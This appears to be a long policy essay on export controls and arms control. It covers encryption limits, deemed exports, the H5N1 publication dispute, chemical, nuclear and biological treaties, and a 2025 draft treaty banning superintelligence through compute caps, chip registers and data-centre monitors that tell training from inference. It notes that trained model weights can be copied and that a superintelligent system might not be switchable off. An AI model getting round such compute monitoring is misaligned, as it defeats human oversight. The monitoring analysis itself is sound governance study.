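Court pressure was only one reason for the change. Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, online shopping needed strong encryption, and the Wassenaar members had relaxed their own list in December 1998. The old limits also left a lasting security weakness. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to use the weak "export-grade" encryption that the sites' software still supported.

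### Deemed exports and the 1985 directive

People can carry technology out of a country by learning it while they work there. US law therefore treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a *deemed export*. A Texas factory, for example, needs a licence before an Iranian engineer there can read the drawings for a controlled reaction vessel or hear a colleague explain them. Permanent residents do not count as foreign, and the usual exemptions for public information and basic research apply.

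The arms regulations have a similar rule. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of breaking it by letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students see technical data from an Air Force drone project. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Although the work took place at a university, Roth could not rely on the exemption for open research because the contract restricted the data.

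In the early 1980s officials had tried to apply such rules much more widely. Physics Today reports that the government kept dozens of unclassified papers out of scientific conferences that foreigners attended. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had commissioned a study of the problem under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. His panel found in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to this.

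President Reagan's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. It says that the results of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, preferably before awarding the grant.

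The directive makes officials choose between secret and open research, with no middle category for papers that are merely sensitive. But agencies may later review grants and classify work already under way, and restrictions "provided in applicable U.S. Statutes" still apply, which leaves room for export-control law. Restrictions on unclassified research grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2008 the Defense Department told its agencies to stop imposing them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

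### Scientists who held back by choice

Before any of these laws existed, physicists restricted publication voluntarily. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission because he feared that Germany would build a bomb. His first attempt failed, largely because the French group under Frédéric Joliot did not take part. By June 1940 a committee of American scientists was reviewing fission papers before publication and sending the sensitive ones to only a few researchers. Journals would print these papers later with the original date so that authors kept their credit.

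One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Quist suggests that the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. But the secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American work on fission had vanished from the journals and wrote to Stalin to urge a bomb project.

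In the 1970s, biologists restricted some experiments without restricting publication. In 1974 a group under Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues worldwide to defer certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the resulting organisms might escape and cause disease. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk, though they still advised against the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules and required its grant holders to follow them.

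The pause held because few laboratories could yet do the work, the leading ones agreed to it, and it was short. It was also easier to accept than secrecy, because scientists could still publish any work they did and the fear was of accidents rather than weapons.

### The bird-flu papers

The H5N1 bird-flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers usually use in place of humans to study flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had done similar work with a less dangerous hybrid virus. Both projects had American government funding. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had submitted his to *Nature*.

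On 30 November the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) asked *Science* to delete details of the methods and mutations from Fouchier's paper, according to the journal editor's statement in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board also wanted changes to Kawaoka's paper. It could only request these changes because the work was unclassified. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier's team "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper. In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers paused experiments of this kind, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

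The board wanted the full papers to go to officials and scientists with a good reason to see them, but no system existed for that. In February the authors presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting. Fouchier made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, although many reports had implied that they had.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, the mutations might help health officials watch for a natural threat, and withholding them could damage international cooperation on flu. The minority disagreed about the results themselves, since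 they thought Fouchier's virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain. They also thought that the paper would help someone misuse it soon, and that surveillance was too weak to benefit quickly.

The US government approved publication in April, but the Dutch government had already intervened. The European Union's export-control list covers technology for developing or producing certain pathogens, including H5N1. In March the Dutch health minister, Edith Schippers, said that Fouchier needed an export permit to send the details outside the Union, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier was prepared to submit the paper without one. He eventually applied, the Dutch government granted the permit, and *Science* published the paper in June, a month after *Nature*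 published Kawaoka's.

Erasmus then challenged the requirement because the list exempts basic scientific research. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds in 2015, as The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains. It therefore remains unclear to European scientists whether a state may require an export licence for a journal article about a listed pathogen.

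US policy shifted from reviewing finished papers to reviewing proposed experiments. The NSABB had complained that review should not start with a manuscript ready for publication. A March 2012 federal policy required agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents and toxins. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of such proposals. The White House issued a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

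On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that paused federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful. The NIH suspended dozens of projects. The order required a new policy within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a published replacement. The government has strong leverage over the laboratories it funds, but all these funding rules give it little direct control over research that companies or foundations finance. The order directed officials to address that gap.

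### Knowledge that papers leave out

Much of the skill needed to make a weapon is *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. If such skill is the main obstacle, a published recipe matters less than it seems. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with American bomb designers. Computer models only approximate an explosion, so designers rely on judgement learned over years from older colleagues and tests. If testing stopped and the designers retired without successors, some of the knowledge could disappear.

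Some historical evidence supports them. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet the Soviets did not explode their copy until August 1949. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until October 1952. Both countries took longer than the wartime American project. These delays do not show how much a lack of skill mattered, however, because both countries also had to build reactors and obtain uranium.

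Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) extends the argument to living organisms, which are harder to handle consistently than metals. The Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, received written procedures from an older site but still needed years of effort and outside specialists to make them work. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained biologists, but the anthrax it sprayed in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. Similarly, Libya, a customer of Khan's network, had operated centrifuges only in small test arrangements by the time it gave up its programme in 2003.

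If this is right, governments gain more by watching people than by censoring papers. Governments have sometimes taken this approach. A science centre in Moscow, set up with Western money in 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills. In 2006 the Security Council called on states to prevent specialised training of Iranians that would help Iran's sensitive nuclear work.

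There is also evidence against the argument. In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design by 1967, though nobody built it. Aum failed with anthrax but made working sarin. In 2016 a small Canadian team assembled horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post, for about $100,000.

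The people in these cases had training, and the Canadians were experts on such viruses. Published information seems to help skilled readers most, which is only somewhat reassuring because many countries have such people. The skill required can also fall as companies sell the difficult steps as a service.

### Does state control of a field keep it secret?

It is plausible that secrecy holds where the state funded a field and employed its researchers from the start, and fails where the private sector or universities already have the knowledge.

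| Case | Who had the knowledge | Did secrecy hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | University physicists | Largely, by voluntary agreement |
| Atomic bomb design, 1942–45 | Government project | Yes against Germany, no against Soviet spies |
| Centrifuges, 1960s | Companies with federal permits | In the United States, but the design spread abroad |
| Hydrogen bomb concepts, 1979 | Government laboratories | No, though finer details stayed secret |
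| Encryption, 1970s–2000 | Spy agencies, then universities and companies | No |
| Bird-flu papers, 2011–12 | University laboratories with federal grants | No |

The atomic bomb and the bird-flu papers broadly fit the hypothesis. The American government paid for the flu research, but the field was already open, and the scientists worked for universities and expected to publish. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* adds that Erasmus had been considering the question since 1997, long before the federal contract.

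Encryption is the clearest counterexample. Governments had dominated the field for decades and employed most of its experts. Between 1970 and 1974, British intelligence worked out the main ideas of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, and kept them secret. American academics discovered the same ideas independently and began publishing them in 1976. Government secrecy covered only the state's own experts, and anyone else with mathematical talent and a computer could repeat their work.

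The 1940 papers are the opposite kind of exception, since university scientists kept a secret without a government order. They were a small group who knew one another and feared Germany. The centrifuge companies also complied, but they depended on federal permits, and knowledge of the machine spread by other routes. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, explained it to American researchers in the late 1950s and then continued his work in West Germany. His design became a basis for Urenco's machines, which Khan copied.

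Whether outsiders can repeat the work seems to explain these results better than who first employed the scientists. Plutonium and enriched uranium require plants that governments can own, license or bomb, and a correct weapon design is of limited use without those materials, whereas encryption requires very little equipment. This revised explanation still rests on a handful of cases, and the sample is biased because secrets that are kept completely never enter the record. The British discovery of public-key encryption, for example, was not public until the government released it in 1997.

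## What pushes controls toward enabling technologies, and what stops them

Making poison gas, a nuclear bomb or a germ weapon takes materials and equipment that governments can license or inspect, but upstream controls reach much further for some of these weapons than for others.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 |
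| What the treaty bans | Toxic chemicals and precursors held for anything but a permitted purpose | Acquiring a bomb, for all members except five | Germs and toxins in types or amounts with no peaceful justification |
| What governments control upstream | Precursors, large chemical plants, reaction vessels | Nuclear material, enrichment equipment, machine tools | Dangerous pathogens, fermenters, machines that build DNA |
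| Route | Precursors and plants in the treaty from the start; equipment outside it | Safeguards in the treaty from the start; trigger list under it; dual-use goods and wider inspections outside it | Yearly reports added under the treaty; export lists and laboratory permits outside it |
| Events behind the controls | Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s | India's test, Iraq's secret programme, the Khan network | Suspicions about the Soviet Union, diverted exports in the early 1990s, the US anthrax letters of 2001 |
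| Strictness | Declaration and inspection, some trade bans, export licences | Inspection of material, export licences | Export licences, permits for some laboratories |
| Left free | Small users, basic research, publication | Enrichment under safeguards, basic research | Nearly all research and production, with no international inspectors |

### A broad ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has the weakest upstream controls of the three treaties, although its ban is broad. Members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that protective or other peaceful purposes do not justify. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used a similar test. But the biological treaty has no schedules, thresholds or inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may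 hold a veto.

According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), the negotiators deliberately left out inspection because the Soviet Union would have found it unacceptably intrusive. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it thought had little military value, and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

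Inspectors would have had a harder job than in the other two fields. They can weigh uranium or compare an ink factory's solvent with its sales, but bacteria multiply, so a sample too small to notice can grow into a large stock within days. Inspectors also learn little about purpose from equipment, because a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*).

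From 1995 the members nevertheless tried to negotiate a verification protocol. The 2001 draft would have required them to declare certain laboratories and plants, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence work and business secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. Members still exchange yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many send none, and nobody checks the reports on site.

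### What pushes controls upstream

Governments have often extended controls after someone evaded the existing ones. Iraq's secret nuclear programme, for example, led to the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list and the Additional Protocol. But the exposure of the Soviet biological weapons programme, an enormous breach of a treaty that Moscow had helped to write, led to years of negotiation and no inspectors. A scandal can persuade governments that they need a control, but they may still lack one that works and that they can all accept.

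Controls also tend to move upstream when a permitted step lies too close to the weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts DF, the binary sarin component, on its strictest schedule for this reason. Nuclear negotiators did not ban the production of bomb material, although a 1957 CIA report quoted by Vaynman and Volpe had said that a country with fairly large civilian reactors and processing facilities needed "only relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme. Many governments wanted nuclear power, whereas DF has almost no civilian users to object to a ban. Whether governments worry about a step seems to depend on how close it is to the weapon, while the number of lawful users affects whether they prohibit it or only monitor it.

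Difficulty in telling civil from military use can also push controls toward enabling technologies. During the nuclear treaty negotiations in 1967, a senior American official argued that intelligence services could often locate a nuclear facility, but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". This was a strong argument for safeguards on civilian plants. With intrusion software, the same difficulty led the Wassenaar members to narrow their control instead.

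Agreement is easier when there are few suppliers. Seven governments could start the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 because few countries then sold reactors or enrichment equipment. Having few suppliers matters most for controls outside a treaty, because a supplier group fails if buyers can go elsewhere. A treaty can cope with many suppliers if nearly every state joins and polices its own companies, but the buyers' governments must then agree too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the most extensive upstream rules of any weapons treaty, covers an industry with thousands of plants.

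### What stops them

Treaty rights to peaceful use give importing countries a legal argument against further controls. Objections based on Article IV of the nuclear treaty helped defeat President Bush's proposal to stop new countries from buying enrichment plants. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. At talks in August 2026, exporting countries still wanted to decide on transfers themselves, while importing countries wanted protection against refusals, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Yet the Australia Group has lengthened its lists for decades despite a similar promise in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Exporting governments write their own licensing laws, so these rights have more force inside a treaty, where importing countries take part in decisions.

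The burden on industry helps explain why inspections reached chemical plants but not biological ones. In an online appendix to their article, Vaynman and Volpe describe the chemical industry of the early 1990s as mature and already heavily regulated. Companies in many countries were used to government inspectors, and a visitor could discover relatively few valuable secrets. The industry helped write the treaty's procedures, which let a plant lock documents in a safe or cover sensitive equipment during a visit.

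Biotechnology was changing much faster. Scientists had learned to move genes between organisms only in the 1970s, and by 2000 regulators had approved more than 125 genetically engineered drugs. Firms depended on research their rivals had not seen, and they strongly opposed inspection. Both industries faced extra paperwork and disruption, so the difference in their opposition probably had more to do with the value of what an inspector might learn than with the ordinary expense of compliance.

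#### The trade-off between transparency and security

Governments have a similar fear about their armed forces. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) analyses it with a model in which one state may arm in secret and another tries to find out. Under an agreement, the second state has to learn enough to catch cheating, but not so much that it gains a large advantage in a war. If inspections that can catch cheating also give it that advantage, there may be no level of access that both states can accept.

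They first work out when a deal can hold without inspections, so that the second state has to rely on its own intelligence services. If we leave out the model's discount for delay, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, G is the gain from having the weapon compared with what the state gets if the deal breaks down, and k is what the state gives up to try. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose. S is the value both states preserve by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

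Suppose λ is 20%, G is 30, k is 1 and S is 12, so the temptation is 5. If intelligence services would detect one failed attempt in ten, the expected loss is about 3.4, which is less than the temptation, and the deal collapses. If they would detect half, the loss is 7.2 and the deal can hold. Inspections can raise this detection rate, τ, to the necessary level, but inspectors may also learn where a base is weak or recruit agents, which hurts even a state that is keeping its promise.

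Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted any inspections that could expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count from outside.

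The test-ban talks of 1963 ran into the same problem. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors working for the IAEA would steal industrial secrets, but the country still joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards. Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons. Nuclear plants reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces, and inspections could show Soviet leaders that West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave the Soviet Union less reason to attack. Fear of espionage is therefore a weaker obstacle to inspections when they reveal little about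 other military capabilities and the inspected state benefits from showing that it is complying.

#### One objection can be enough

Consensus rules let a few governments hold up all the others. In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group on strengthening the treaty, including its verification. The group decides by consensus, and although most delegations broadly supported its draft, Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Italy's ambassador warned that the process might collapse if they could not finish at the last session, scheduled for 7–11 December. Even the agreed passages on verification largely list subjects for later discussion, so they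 would not by themselves lead to laboratory inspections.

Governments can sometimes bypass a veto, as the EU did when Russia blocked new entries on the Wassenaar lists. This works for export licences, which each government can issue alone, but sending inspectors into a country that refuses to admit them requires force or a binding order from the Security Council.

### A theory based on two features of technology

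Vaynman and Volpe combine several of these causes in a theory of when states manage to control weapons. They begin with *distinguishability*, which is how easily observers can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. They judge it by whether the military and civilian versions look alike, whether countries develop them in similar ways, whether armies deploy them in recognisable patterns, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. If distinguishability is low, other states need closer inspection to detect cheating.

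The other variable is *integration*, how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A technology with many uses and a low cost per unit scores high. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon may learn about many unrelated weapons and products, so governments are less willing to admit inspectors.

The paper applies this scheme to 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons. It divides some of their histories into periods because the technology changed, which gives 29 episodes.

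| Civil and military use | Integration | Episodes | What the theory expects | What the authors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | 2 | Few obstacles to agreement | Agreements on long-range missiles from the 1970s and on weapons in orbit in 1967 |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | 6 | Agreements with close inspection or a narrow scope | Agreements on chemical, nuclear and early biological weapons; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
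| Easy to tell apart | High | 16 | Agreements with little or no inspection | Some agreement in every episode, three of them imposed on defeated countries; eight relied on national intelligence alone |
| Hard to tell apart | High | 5 | Almost no agreements | None on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space weapons after 1970; one on biological weapons, without verification |

They call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect military AI to fall into it.

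Rockets are useful evidence because the military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart over time. In the 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its missiles. During talks on a missile freeze in 1964, the United States wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and used well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles.

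Better spy satellites could also explain that agreement. Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence assessment stressed the physical differences between the rockets. The two explanations are hard to separate, since analysts needed satellites to see those differences.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. When the superpowers tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that a comprehensive ban could not be verified, and that the close satellite inspections needed to attempt verification might reveal too much about American military and civilian systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

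### Where the theory stops

Vaynman and Volpe chose the categories, coded the technologies and judged how well each episode fitted their theory. They counted 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as contrary. They published their coding rules and case studies, so others can check the work, but independent coders might have found less support.

Chemical and biological weapons show how much the study's classification depends on judgement. It codes the two technologies identically from 1953 onward. In both, civil and military uses are hard to tell apart, and integration is low in the armed forces and high in the economy. Yet the study puts chemicals in the group where agreement with close inspection is possible and biology in the dead zone, based on whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each set of negotiations. Its account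 of the two industries is convincing, but it comes from the history of the talks. The two variables alone would not have predicted that only one of the treaties would get inspectors.

The data set also leaves out most enabling technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe limited it to weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They excluded components and means of production, such as semiconductors, vacuum pumps and high-performance computers. They thought including these would unduly favor the theory, since most are widely used and hard to classify by purpose, and states have had little interest in restraining them. Vaynman and Volpe say that no international agreement limits these technologies. This is true of owning or making them, but suppliers have agreed to license some exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists certain vacuum pumps and the Wassenaar Arrangement lists certain computers, though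 the theory would place these goods in the dead zone. Such agreements may be possible because export licensing does not require inspectors in a rival's factories.

The theory explains whether states reach an agreement and how they monitor it, but not why the scope of controls grows later. The coding for nuclear technology stays the same from 1945 to 2020, so it cannot explain when governments added the trigger list, the dual-use list and the Additional Protocol. The coding for chemicals also did not change in 1987, when the Soviet Union accepted the mandatory inspections that Western governments had insisted on for years.

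The paper acknowledges that politics matters but sets it aside to isolate the effect of technology. Vaynman's 2026 book takes up the political side. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader taking power, can make arms control possible. The Soviet reversal on chemical inspections came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took office.

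## Would an AI ban reach computer chips?

The October 2025 statement asks governments to prohibit superintelligence. If a treaty prohibited nothing else, inspectors could establish a breach only by finding a superintelligent system, and by then the treaty would have failed. Inspectors who find a nuclear bomb can still take it apart. But the owner of a trained AI system can copy its model weights to other computers, and many supporters of the ban doubt that anyone could reliably switch off a superintelligent system.

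Earlier tests would not solve the problem. Scher and colleagues, who have written a full draft treaty for such a ban, would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. They chose instead to limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Computation needs machines that someone has to buy, house and power, so a ban on superintelligence would also regulate chips.

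### From the end product back to the factory

Scher and colleagues belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They published the draft in November 2025 and conceded that the political will for it did not exist. They wanted a ban that would hold if governments adopted one, so the draft shows how far convinced supporters think the controls must go. Negotiators who feared superintelligence less might agree to narrower controls.

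In Article I, members promise not to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) "by any means" and not to allow activities that "materially advance toward ASI". The second promise already goes beyond a narrow ban. Scher and colleagues added it because nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous, so a developer could pass that point by accident.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ink maker with forty tonnes of thiodiglycol can show what the solvent is for. Under the draft, governments would presume that any AI developer who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's real purpose.

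Under Article IV, members would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would submit all the training code and data, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 would need no permission. Existing models would have a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training, because many of them passed 10^24 long ago and anyone can download their weights. A technical body set up by the members could make exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

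Companies had already trained models using more computation than the main cap would allow. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Nobody considers those models superintelligent. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to allow for error and for better training methods, much as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran capped uranium enrichment far below weapons grade.

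#### Sixteen chips

A cap on computation is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the computers are, so Article V covers every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The H100 is a data-centre chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Members would have 120 days to find all such clusters and move them to declared sites open to inspection. They would update their registers at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction. Private owners could keep their chips, though a small firm might have to move its machines into a larger data centre and use them remotely.

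Scher and colleagues chose sixteen partly by arithmetic. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a low-precision number format common in AI work. Sixteen of them, busy half the time, perform

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that rate, an undeclared cluster of sixteen chips would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would take two years to reach the main ban's threshold of 10^24. It would reach the 10^23 cap on further training of existing models in 73 days.

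| H100 chips, busy half the time | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How easily others could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | With great difficulty |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easily |

The last column gives the draft's estimates. They assume that large clusters work as efficiently as small ones, which makes the times for large clusters too short, but correcting for this would not change the pattern. A register of chips is not enough to enforce the cap, because a large, lawful, fully declared data centre could break it in about a day. Doing so would not by itself produce a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computation one would take.

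Article VII therefore puts monitors inside the data centres. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If the monitors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The monitors' main task would be to distinguish training from *inference*, which means running a finished model. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could restrict a cluster to inference. Chips that report on their own use would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop.

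#### Factories, memory and lithography

Article VI extends the controls to manufacturing, because a register of existing chips goes out of date as soon as a factory ships new ones. Monitors would follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a declared site. They would also follow *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Scher and colleagues suggest also watching the supply of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. If monitors could not track a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. The members' Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could limit total annual production.

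The trade rules are stricter for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but they would need the whole Council's consent to sell the equipment, even to another member. The drafters worried that a country might join, build up an industry and then leave, and a factory can produce chips for many years, whereas a chip is useful for only a few. Sales of either to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any advanced chip, even one with no connection to AI. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre or finer processes, which would cover many ordinary products.

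The Chemical Weapons Convention also had upstream controls from the start. In the draft, each step checks the one before it. Members need to see the clusters to verify the cap, and they need factory records to know that they have seen all the clusters. The ban extends upstream mainly because its members distrust one another. Governments that trusted one another could stop at Article I, though the draft plainly assumes that the United States and China would not.

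Stricter hardware controls could also replace some inspections. If members destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories, a member that cheated would first have to rebuild the industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. They rejected this option because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. The draft also restricts research into training methods and chip design.

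### Chip controls without a ban

Governments already control AI chips. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export controls on advanced computing chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The bureau tightened the controls a year later. In a subsequent notice, it said they were meant to limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

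In December 2024 the bureau moved the controls further up the supply chain. It added eight entries to its control list and revised eight others, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment, and related software and technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The same rule extended American jurisdiction to more goods made abroad. Article VI of the draft covers much the same objects.

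In January 2025, under the Biden administration, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It also added an entry for the weights of certain AI models, which would have extended control from chips to trained systems. Chip companies and American allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026.

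#### The H200 sales

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a faster version of the H100. In January 2026 the bureau replaced its presumption of denial for such sales with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the exports could not reduce the supply available to Americans. Chips that entered the United States on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

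Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that by May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of 272,000 older chips to Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, based on licensing data that a congressional committee released. China itself then restricted imports of the H200 to encourage its companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

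#### Renting the chips instead

A company that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country and use it over the internet. For years the bureau advised that export rules did not apply to such rentals, because the data centre sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that advice.

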